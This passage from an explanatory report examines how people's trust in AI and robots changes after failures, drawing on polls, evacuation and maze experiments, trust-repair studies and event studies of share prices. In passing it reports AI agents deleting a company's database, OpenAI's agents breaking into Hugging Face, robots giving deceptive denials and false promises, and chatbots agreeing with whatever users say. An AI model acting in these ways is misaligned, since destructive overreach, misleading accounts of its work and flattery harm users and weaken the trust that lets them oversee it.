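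By September, AI was also an election issue. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. People can come to see AI as riskier without expecting more harm in their own daily lives, so YouGov's headline need not conflict with Quinnipiac's steady figure. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. They too may have been thinking of jobs, elections or rogue agents.

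Even a clear fall in trust in "AI" after July would not prove spillover, because some respondents would have been thinking of OpenAI's products. To test for spillover properly, researchers would need to ask people separately about OpenAI, its competitors and unrelated uses of AI, shortly before and after they heard the news.

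## Do people use an AI less after seeing it fail?

Polls measure what people say about AI, which can differ from how they use it. In experiments with guide robots, many people who had seen the robot fail said they no longer trusted it, then followed it anyway. The share who followed a robot after seeing it fail ranged from under 12% to 100% across experiments.

### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

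In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had 26 people each follow a robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016). Minutes later, while the participant was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot when it directed them away from the clearly marked exits.

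All 13 people who had seen the robot fail still followed it, as did all 13 who hadn't. (Computerworld reported that all 26 had seen the failure, but the paper's abstract says half had.) With only 13 people, the true share who would follow a robot in that corridor after seeing it fail could be as low as about 75%.

The researchers also tried other failures on a few more people. Five saw the robot stop moving and heard from a researcher that it had broken down, and all five followed it in the emergency. In another test, the robot pointed to a dark room piled with furniture. Two people did as it directed, and most of the group didn't leave the way they had come in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that only errors during the emergency itself discouraged some people from following the robot.

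The participants who had seen no failure may also have relied on the robot too much. They already knew one way out, so following the robot made sense only if its route was very likely to be safe. The best defence of their choice is that an emergency robot, unlike an exit sign, might have had information about where the fire was.

### Simulations in which people abandoned the robot

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports a very different result from an earlier on-screen experiment by the same research group. In a virtual office, a robot led people to a meeting room either directly or by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. When the robot had taken the direct route, 71% of people followed it to an exit, compared with 24% when it had taken the detour.

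A later virtual experiment by Nayyar and Wagner found a smaller drop. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that 75% followed a robot that had made no mistake and 60% followed one that had. Among participants who also saw a crowd running the other way, 45% followed the robot if it had made no mistake and fewer than 12% if it had.

The table sets these results beside two maze games, described below:

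| Setting | Used the robot after it did well | Used the robot after it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Maze game with a cash bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Maze game with a simulated emergency | 97% | about 50% |
| Virtual office | 71% | 24% |
| Real building with smoke | 100% | 100% |
| Later virtual office | 75% | 60% |
| Later virtual office, crowd running the other way | 45% | under 12% |

Wagner attributes the difference between the on-screen and real-corridor results to the fight-or-flight response, which changes how people make decisions when they believe they are in danger. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, where some of the team worked, adds that the robot may have become an "authority figure" to people under time pressure.

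The participants may instead have been obeying the researchers. They knew they were in an experiment and had already been told to follow this robot once, so they may have assumed that following it again was part of the task and that nobody would let them get hurt. In that case, the result is weak evidence about trust in robots. Wagner acknowledges that staging a convincing emergency is hard when people know they are in a study, and that attempts to confirm simulation results with physical robots have had mixed success.

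The earlier mistake reduced the number of people who followed the robot by a fifth when there was no crowd and by about three quarters when there was one. People may therefore hold a failure against a system mainly when something else offers them a different answer. Someone using a coding agent alone during a late-night outage is under time pressure like the people in the corridor, and has no crowd, but none of these experiments tested such a case.

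### Using a robot without trusting it

*The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015) measured both what people said and what they did. Online participants had to escape from two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot went straight to the exit, while a bad one either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it or stopped in the wrong corner.

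In the first version, participants could earn a $1 bonus for each maze, but the bonus shrank to zero if they took too long. Sixty people used a bad robot in the first maze. When they chose whether to use it again in the second maze, only 24 said they trusted it, but 42 used it. The drop in use was not statistically significant.

In the second version, participants imagined they would die if they didn't get out within 60 seconds. About a third of those who had used a bad robot still said they trusted it, about the same share as before, but only about half used it again. Stated trust therefore predicted use fairly well when participants imagined their lives were at stake, but poorly when they were playing for a dollar.

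The comments from the bonus version help explain why. Of the 42 who used a bad robot again, 15 gave curiosity as a reason and 9 thought it was still better than having no robot. Six expected it to do better next time, and 6 hadn't realised it had done badly.

Participants had read that people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and 50 cents alone. Anyone who wanted the money should have used the robot again only if they thought it had at least an even chance of doing well. Under the counting model, someone who starts with no information and sees one failure puts that chance at a third. But only about half of the participants said money was their main motive, and giving up a few cents out of curiosity isn't a mistake.

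People may keep using an AI after it fails if they don't notice the failure. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. They also tried one that kept driving into a wall, but dropped that version because participants didn't understand that the robot had failed.

### Why people miss the first failure

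Automation complacency is when people check an automated system less than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that it happens when people are doing several things at once and their other tasks compete with the machine for attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

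Complacency can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the 18 engineering students who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis made commission errors.

Users can reasonably check somewhat less as an agent succeeds, because each success is evidence that checks are less necessary. But a user can reason correctly at every step and still end up trusting a bad agent. In the earlier example, a $3 review prevents $100 of damage, so reviewing pays only if the agent fails more than 3% of the time. A user who starts with no information and sees 32 successes in a row will estimate the failure rate at 1 in 34, or 2.9%, and can sensibly stop reviewing. However, an agent that fails 5% of the time has a 19% chance of producing such a run, so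 about a fifth of its users would stop too soon.

If the damage is obvious, users will learn of their mistake from the next failure, which will cost $100. If it isn't, as when an agent writes a faulty backup script, they may go months without learning anything. Reviewing one task in ten at random would cost an average of 30 cents per task. It would catch a failure only about once in every 200 tasks, but a user who reviews nothing may never catch one.

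### Practising with failures

If complacency comes from not seeing failures, showing people some failures in advance might prevent it. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Twenty-four people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers measured complacency by how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked significantly more, though still not always enough.

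This study is the best evidence that a visible failure can improve calibration, because it measured checking directly and the aid made mistakes that checking would reveal. Participants also learned without anyone suffering a loss.

However, the benefit seems to be limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, ran a similar experiment, also with 24 people, in which the failures were missed alarms. Some participants experienced these in training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Experience made people less complacent about the alarms and reduced their omission errors. It did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or reduce their commission errors, though an experiment this small could have missed a modest effect.

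For agents, this would mean that a user who has seen one delete a database will watch for deletions but may still believe its report that all the tests passed. The owner of the online school became more careful in this selective way. His caution is well calibrated if other kinds of failure are rare or do little harm, but if they are frequent and serious, it doesn't protect him from them.

Training can also teach the wrong failure rate. If an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and a trainer plants one failure among 10 practice tasks, trainees who judge by the practice tasks will expect it to fail 100 times as often as it does. Seeing the failure helps them recognize others, but they also need the true rate, if it is known, to decide how often to check the agent's work.

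These results don't show that a real, public failure has the same effect as training. Unlike someone who reads about a failure in the news, the participants saw it themselves, in the task they were about to do, and had the information they needed to catch the next one. Both experiments also tested people soon after training, so they don't show whether people would keep up the extra checking through months of trouble-free work.

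### Chatbots and coding agents

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 seem to show people using AI more while trusting it less. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), an analysis for the polling company Morning Consult, reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who said they did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

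The decline is less clear in Laughlin's other measure, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average for ten AI brands rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Over the whole period, then, trust in the brands and use of chatbots both rose.

These totals also can't show that the same people are using AI more and trusting it less. Perhaps younger people took up chatbots while older people, 48% of whom told Morning Consult that they don't trust AI at all, grew more hostile without having used one. And the brand question was whether people trust a company "to do the right thing". Irlenbusch cites Duran and Pozzi's distinction between reliance, which can rest on something having worked regularly, and trust, which often involves expecting good intentions. A user can think badly of OpenAI and still find that ChatGPT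 usually gets their spreadsheet formulas right.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) breaks down trust in AI by how often people use it. In November 2025, 80% of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information AI provides, compared with 20% of those who never used it. A quarter of weekly users and almost half of occasional users had little or no trust in it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but it could equally be that people who trust AI use it more, or that those who had a bad experience stopped using it and no longer count as users. NORC measured trust only once, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

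Software developers show more clearly that use can rise while trust falls. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%. Developers can test code before they depend on it, so they have less need to trust the tool that wrote it.

Usage logs come closer to showing how much people check an agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions, in which users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

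The first result alone looks like complacency, but together the two results may mean that experienced users stopped approving routine steps one by one and started watching for signs of trouble. That is sensible when mistakes unfold slowly and users can reverse them. Watching would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. People whose agents failed badly may also have quit before they became experienced users, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

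These averages don't show what a user does after a failure. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often the same person approves actions, and how long they spend reading each request, before and after the failure. They would also need to compare those changes with changes among similar users whose agents didn't fail.

### When it makes sense to carry on

Even a poor agent can be worth using if its work is cheap to check. Suppose that doing a task by hand costs $20, reviewing the agent's work costs $3 and an undetected failure does $100 of damage. If the review catches every failure and the user redoes the failed tasks by hand, an agent that succeeds half the time costs an average of $3 + 50% × $20 = $13 per task. The user saves $7 per task without having to trust the agent. A developer who says that AI code is unreliable but uses it every day may be making this trade-off.

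The saving depends on how many failures the review catches. If it catches only 80%, the average cost rises to $21, and the user would do better working by hand. People easily overestimate how well they check, as did the students who opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

People may also keep using an AI after seeing it fail because the benefit is large or the alternative is worse. A small company that can't afford a programmer may reasonably keep an agent that sometimes breaks things if the company can restore what breaks. An employee's use of an AI tool isn't evidence of trust if their manager requires it.

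Continued use is harder to defend when a user leaves the agent's permissions unchanged after it has misused them, or approves commands faster than anyone could read them. It is also harder to defend when the user expects the agent to do better next time even though nothing about it has changed. Six people in the maze said they used a bad robot again because they expected it to do better, and it did just as badly the second time.

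## What restores trust after a failure, and is the restored trust justified?

Trust usually returns if the system works well afterwards, whatever anyone says about the failure. An apology or explanation sometimes speeds this up, but the effects vary widely between experiments. Most researchers have tested only whether trust rises, not whether the increase is justified. In some of their experiments, the machine was no more reliable after it apologised than before.

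### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Most of the research compares four kinds of message. If a warehouse robot picks the wrong box, it can apologise ("I'm sorry"), explain ("I misread the serial number"), promise ("I'll get the next one right") or deny responsibility ("Somebody put the wrong label on it"). *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes how each is supposed to work. An apology encourages people to forgive the mistake, an explanation tells them what caused it, and a promise helps them forget it by turning their attention to the future. A denial shifts the blame, and Esterwood says it works by misinforming people, because it usually relies on false information.

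Only the explanation is meant to restore trust by teaching people something about the machine, and it teaches them something only if it is true. The other three could just as easily raise trust in a machine that is about to repeat the same mistake.

Studies conflict on whether apologies repair trust. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three robot studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. Their later meta-analysis combined 22 studies that each included a group with no attempt at trust repair, and found that apologies don't always help, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*.

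Differences in the robots, their mistakes and the timing of the messages may partly explain why trust repair strategies have mixed effects. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) adds that people differ in experience, ability and motivation, and that researchers have paid little attention to these differences.

The best evidence that timing matters comes from the virtual office experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in which a robot took a roundabout route before a fire alarm sounded. In some versions, the robot also apologised or promised to do better. The apology or promise restored trust if it came when the robot asked people to follow it again, but not if it came straight after the mistake, even though the robot's record was the same in both cases.

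### Three mistakes by the same robot

In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested whether attempts to repair trust still work when a robot keeps failing. In a simulated warehouse, 240 people each worked with a robot to put ten boxes on a conveyor belt. The robot picked up a box, and the person checked its serial number against a screen. The team gained a point for a correct box and lost a point for a wrong one. The robot chose the wrong box three times and gave the same kind of message each time.

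None of the four messages fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects, and denials were the least effective. Esterwood and Robert measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so we can't tell whether the first message worked better than the third. In another experiment, which Esterwood summarises, people rated their trust after each mistake, and the repairs made a significant difference only after the second mistake.

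In *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information press release about the study, Esterwood treats the result as a problem that better repair strategies should solve. But the robot got three boxes out of ten wrong. Under the counting model described earlier, someone who started with no information and saw that record would estimate its success rate at 67%. If an apology had restored people's trust to its level before the first mistake, they would probably have trusted the robot too much.

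The press release also raises the better objection that people who stop using a robot may never learn that it has improved. This is the hot-stove effect again. An apology could help by persuading people to try the robot once more, but they would still need to watch how it performed.

### Why lies do lasting damage

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) compared how trust recovers after selfish behaviour alone and after selfish behaviour with a lie. Its 262 participants believed they were playing with another person, so the results may not carry over to machines. But the experiment measured trust with money and followed it over seven rounds, which few studies of AI have done.

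In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers controlled the partner, who returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Participants found out what the partner would have returned even when they kept the $6, so everyone had the same evidence about the partner.

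Half of the participants had also received notes before the first two rounds in which the partner falsely promised to return $12. Then, before round 3, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 from then on, both, or nothing. The table shows roughly how often participants passed the money in rounds 3 to 6, worked out from the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report:

| Message before round 3 | Partner had not lied | Partner had lied |
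|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% |
| Promise | 86% | 47% |
| Apology and promise | 79% | 50% |

The apology alone had no significant effect. When the partner had not lied, the promise raised the share of people who passed the money in round 3 by 58 percentage points. The effect shrank to 15 points by round 5, and Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that it would eventually have disappeared, because the partner's fair behaviour was also persuading people who had received no promise. After a lie, the same promise raised the share in round 3 by only about 7 points.

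The effect of the lie itself grew over time. In round 3, people who had received no further message passed the money about equally often whether or not the partner had lied. By round 6, those whose partner had lied passed it 36 percentage points less often, because trust had recovered much faster among those who had not been lied to. Lying earned the partner about $3.60 more per round in rounds 1 and 2, but then cost the partner about $2.50 per round, which cancelled the gain within three rounds.

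People had good reason to discount a promise from someone whose last two promises were false. It is less clear that they should also have given less weight to the partner's fair returns, which were the same in both groups. One defence is that someone who has lied may be more likely to behave well for a while and then cheat. The partner in this game never did that, so the people who stayed away lost money.

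The people who believed the promise in round 3 were right only because the researchers had decided that the partner would honor it. Since the note cost nothing to send, a partner who planned to keep everything again could have sent the same one, and it would have persuaded just as many people.

This experiment seems to contradict the one in which an accountant's apology restored trust after an accusation of incompetence. But as Schweitzer and colleagues point out, the accountant also promised that it would not happen again. That promise may have been the main reason trust recovered. Participants in that study were also judging a stranger on video, and had not had any money taken from them.

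### Which apologies people like from chatbots

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot. Participants read conversations between the chatbot and a user called Alice, in which it got the time of a reservation wrong, invented a research paper, or suggested nursing and teaching when she had said she liked solving problems and working in teams. In a rote apology, the chatbot said only "I'm sorry". In an empathic one, it acknowledged the trouble the mistake might cause, and in an explanatory one, it gave a reason for the mistake. It gave the same corrected answer after each apology.

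Which apology people preferred depended on the mistake. For the wrong time, they preferred the explanatory apology, followed by the empathic one and then the rote one. For the stereotyped career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, and some saw the explanation, which mentioned biased training data, as an excuse. For the invented paper, they had no significant preference.

These are preferences between messages, and people can like a message that doesn't help them predict what the chatbot will do next. The researchers wrote the apologies themselves and did not test whether a real chatbot's explanation would be accurate. In every conversation, the corrected answer was right and Alice was satisfied with it, which real users can't count on.

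To explain the invented paper, the chatbot said that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. This explanation is useful, but anyone who believes it should expect more invented papers and has reason to check the chatbot's next reference rather than trust it. Participants said they would be less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after an invented paper than after a wrong time, but Ashktorab and colleagues did not report whether the type of apology affected this.

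### A delivery robot that was not worth trusting

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 16 people who each completed 60 simulated deliveries of medicine in a hospital. For each delivery, they could send a robot on its own or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. When it failed, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation that included a fix, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

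The researchers assumed that at any moment a person is in a state of either high or low trust, which nobody can observe directly. They estimated the state from what people chose to do. In the high state, people almost always sent the robot, and in the low state they did so about half the time. The model then estimates how likely each event is to move a person from one state to the other:

| What happened | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
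|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial preserved trust best, and the long explanation restored it best. With so few participants, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The robot also gave a message after every failure, so there is no way to tell whether any of the messages worked better than saying nothing.

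Participants earned 50 points when the robot made a delivery successfully, lost 100 when it failed, and always earned 30 when they steered it by hand. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned an average of 75% × 50 − 25% × 100 = 12.5 points. Sending it would have been the better choice only if it had succeeded more than about 87% of the time. Unless avoiding the effort of steering was worth more than 17.5 points per delivery to them, any message that persuaded participants to keep sending the robot made them worse off on average.

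Some of the messages were also misleading. One long explanation blamed a smudged camera and said that a staff member had cleaned it, "so this won't happen again". But the robots in the fleet kept failing a quarter of the time. Each delivery used a robot with a different name, so people never saw whether a particular robot failed again after such a promise.

Denial may have worked so much better in the hospital than in the warehouse because people in the hospital couldn't check it. In the warehouse, people could see that the robot had brought the wrong box, and the same robot kept denying it. In the hospital, a robot said that nobody had been there to receive the medicine, and people had no way to know whether that was true. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen that fits this pattern. A robot that strayed from a person's directions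 regained the most trust by blaming outside causes. The earlier finding that apologies blaming outside causes may work differently for AI than for humans is a reason for caution. But if denials work best when nobody can check them, their success is weak evidence that the trust is deserved.

Mangalindan and colleagues advise against deceptive denials. They see nothing wrong with a robot denying a mistake it didn't make, and such a denial could improve calibration by stopping people from blaming the wrong part of a system.

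### Explaining a refusal as it happens

A true explanation can correct undertrust. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire for 30 seconds because it was helping somebody leave the building, which the player couldn't see. It told half of the players only that it was busy, and told the others what it was doing. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game:

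| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but players who received it ended the game with trust close to its starting level. The final difference of 1.7 points was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Players who were told only "I'm busy" also regained about two points as the robot went back to helping them.

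A longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.8 points with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls were almost the same size. "I'm busy" is also rather curt, so some of the benefit may have come from the robot not seeming rude.

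The refusal was a good decision, so players who trusted the robot less because of it were mistaken, and the explanation gave them the fact they were missing. When an agent deletes a database, by contrast, the loss of trust responds to a real weakness. This case also differs from the earlier study of financial advice, in which people who read why a fund had lost money ended up with about the same trust as people who did not. However, the players could not check the robot's explanation, and a robot that was simply stuck could have given the same one.

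### When an AI catches someone else's mistake

A system can also respond to an error by fixing it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects trust in the person who made the mistake and the AI that caught it. The 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser missed it at first. The adviser then noticed the mistake by consulting a rule book, by asking an AI to check, or when an AI monitoring the conversation pointed it out. The final schedule was always correct.

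The mistake still cost the adviser trust. Participants rated how likely they were to use the same adviser again, from 1 to 7:

| Who caught mistakes | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI that the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI that monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The three drops did not differ statistically significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The drop looked smaller with an AI involved, which would make sense, since an adviser's mistakes matter less if something reliable catches them.

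Catching the mistake did not significantly increase trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants held the adviser responsible because they were dealing with the adviser directly. Participants may also have expected an AI to know the course rules. If so, one correct catch should hardly change their trust in it. Still, they had better evidence about the AI when it caught a mistake than when there was none to catch, because a checker that doesn't work at all would also report no mistakes when there are none.

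For agents, this suggests that adding a second AI to check the first may make the work more reliable without restoring much trust in the agent that made the mistake. Users' trust would be well calibrated if they trusted the agent less but the whole system as much as before. In this study, however, trust in the adviser and the AI as a team also fell somewhat after a mistake, even though the team produced a correct schedule every time. The AI never missed a mistake or flagged an allowed course during the experiment, so participants never learned how reliable its checks were.

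### Repairing trust and dampening it

Whether restoring trust is good depends on how the user's trust compares with the system's reliability. In the earlier example, an agent succeeds 95% of the time, and reviewing its work saves money unless the success rate is above 97%. A user who believes the rate is 99% skips the reviews. After a failure, the user lowers the estimate to 96% and correctly starts reviewing. If a moving apology then raises the estimate to 98%, the user will stop reviewing again and lose money.

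Repair would help a user who trusts the same agent so little that they do its work by hand at greater cost.

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, a 2020 paper by Ewart de Visser and colleagues, proposes that a robot should repair trust when its partner trusts it too little and reduce trust when its partner trusts it too much, for instance by lowering expectations or pointing out its own limits. They also argue that each interaction adds to or subtracts from a store of goodwill, which affects how people react to the next failure. The aim is for trust to match reliability over a long relationship, so the best response to one failure may be to leave trust at its lower level.

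Dampening trust would be most useful after a success that could easily have been a failure. For example, an agent might report that the backup script it wrote ran, but that nobody had yet tried to restore anything from the backup. A user who heard only that the script ran would count it as a full success. In the delivery experiment, a robot that dampened trust would have told people that it failed one delivery in four and that they would score more by steering it themselves.

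The theory has been tested far less than apologies have. Two studies described earlier give it some indirect support. People who had seen an aid fail in training checked its work more carefully, and people who had received fuller information about an automated car did not lose trust when it malfunctioned. Both interventions came before the failure that mattered, when users had time to adjust.

Dampening also requires an agent to have accurate estimates of its user's trust and its own reliability. Models such as the one by Mangalindan and colleagues could estimate the user's trust, and the researchers hope designers will use their model to adjust trust as people work. But a designer could also use it simply to increase trust. To do that, by the model's estimates, the robot should deny responsibility for a failure when people still trust it and give a long explanation when they don't. If the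 robot had followed this advice in that experiment, most people would have ended up with fewer points.

### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

A language model can apologise whether or not anybody has fixed anything. Ashktorab and colleagues note that chatbots learn from vast amounts of human writing and apologise fluently and often. The written "confession" by the agent that deleted PocketOS's database is an example. One conversation does not normally change the model behind an agent, so a promise to be more careful may not carry over even to the next session unless the product saves it or the user adds it to the agent's instructions.

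By Bayes' rule, an agent's apology is evidence that the flaw behind a failure has been fixed only if agents with unfixed flaws apologise less often than agents with fixed ones. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has fixed the flaw. If the agent apologises 99% of the time whether or not the flaw is fixed, the probability after an apology is still 30%.

A user can test an agent's apologies and explanations by accusing it of a mistake it didn't make. If the agent apologises just as fully as it would for a real mistake and explains why it made this one, its apologies and explanations carry little information. This is a realistic worry because many chatbots tend to agree with whatever the user says.

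An agent's account can still be a useful lead. If the agent reports that it found a login key in an unrelated file, the user can look for the key and check the command log. Any increase in trust should then come from what the user finds. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) argue that apologies are worthwhile partly because they can carry information that helps people calibrate their trust. Their twelve components of an apology include regret, an explanation, a promise to reform and "demonstration", which means carrying out what the apology promised. In their example, a waiter who spilled coffee on a customer's book while looking at a phone replaces the book and puts the phone away, both of which the customer can see.

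### What should raise trust again

A stated cause is useful if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. "The model made an error of judgement" fits any failure, but users can test the claim that "the agent could delete live data because every key had full permissions" and use it to identify other systems at risk. However, the form of a specific explanation is easy to imitate. In the delivery experiment, long explanations that gave a cause and a fix restored the most trust, although the robots' success rate never changed.

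Testing the fix gives better evidence if an unfixed agent could fail the tests. Suppose the flaw made an agent fail in 5% of runs, and the user again starts with a 30% belief that it has been fixed. One clean run raises that belief only to 31%, because the agent would probably have succeeded even with the flaw. Sixty clean runs raise it to 90%, because a flawed agent would pass all sixty only about 5% of the time.

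A new failure rate means little without the number of runs behind it. If an agent has failed 4 times in 100 runs and fails twice in the next 100, its maker can say that it has halved the failure rate. Yet a drop at least that large would happen about a quarter of the time if nothing had changed. A drop from 400 failures in 10,000 runs to 200 would almost never happen by chance. Even a perfect result leaves room for doubt:

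| Test runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The runs also have to resemble the work the user will give the agent. An agent that passes 3,000 tests on small, tidy projects may still fail on an old database with misleading file names. Similarly, training a model on the failed task may fix only that task.

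Testing an agent's behaviour becomes impractical when the disaster is rare. Showing that an agent deletes live data in fewer than 1 run in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a deletion, and the next update to the model would make much of that evidence outdated. A safeguard that works whatever the agent does is easier to test. After Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, a customer could check the change by deleting an empty volume and trying to restore it.

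## Do investors and customers punish companies for AI failures?

A company's shares tend to fall when its AI fails in public. Research on cyberattacks suggests that a large company usually loses about 1% of its value or less, while a small one can lose much more. There is less evidence about customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's revenue grew quickly over the following months and stalled in October.

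Share prices and customer spending, unlike trust ratings, reflect decisions with real money at stake, but it is hard to tell how much an AI failure affected them.

### How an event study works

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the method. The researcher uses past returns to estimate how strongly a company's shares move with the market or with their industry. Applying that estimate to the market's return on the day of the news gives the return the shares should have had without it. The difference is the abnormal return:

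abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and a is its average return when the market doesn't move. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to react.

Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market (b = 1.2, a = 0), and news of an AI failure breaks on Monday:

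| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.0% | −1.2% | −5.2% | −4.0% |
| Tuesday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
| Wednesday | +1.0% | +1.2% | +2.0% | +0.8% |

The total is −3.7%. If the company was worth $20 billion, its shareholders lost about $740 million.

That could still be chance. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 points on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over three days is about 3.5 points (2 × √3), and the share would fall by at least 3.7% in roughly one ordinary three-day period in seven. A single case therefore rarely proves much. Averaging over 120 unrelated events would cut the standard error to about 0.3 points, small enough to detect an average loss of 1%.

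An abnormal return also doesn't measure lost trust. Investors care about future profits, so the $740 million includes any fines, compensation and repairs they expect the company to pay for. If they expect those to cost $300 million, only $440 million reflects customers they think the company will lose. Prices respond only to surprises, so investors who expected an agent to delete a database eventually may hardly react when it does, even if the accident is expensive.

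### Share prices after AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' value on average. Shares fell further at small companies than at large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures cost the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

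The difference between small and large companies could come from their size alone, even if investors judge both equally harshly. A failure that costs $10 million takes 2% off a company worth $500 million, but only 0.005% off one worth $200 billion. The trend over time may exist because companies now depend on AI for more of their business, because the failures have become more serious, or because investors are paying more attention.

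*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at five US banks and financial firms. If that were typical, a bank worth $200 billion would lose about $42 billion.

Five firms are too few to support that conclusion. One firm that lost 85% and four that lost 5% each would also have an average loss of 21%, although the typical loss would be 5%. Even without an outlier, if the five losses had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from a loss of about 46% to a gain of about 4%. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without them. Some of these firms may have been in trouble for other reasons, and any bad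 news can sharply lower a weak firm's share price.

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8% on 8 February 2023, losing about $100 billion in value, as news spread of a mistake in an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard. The advertisement had wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The US market fell by only about 1% that day, so the wider market explains little of the drop.

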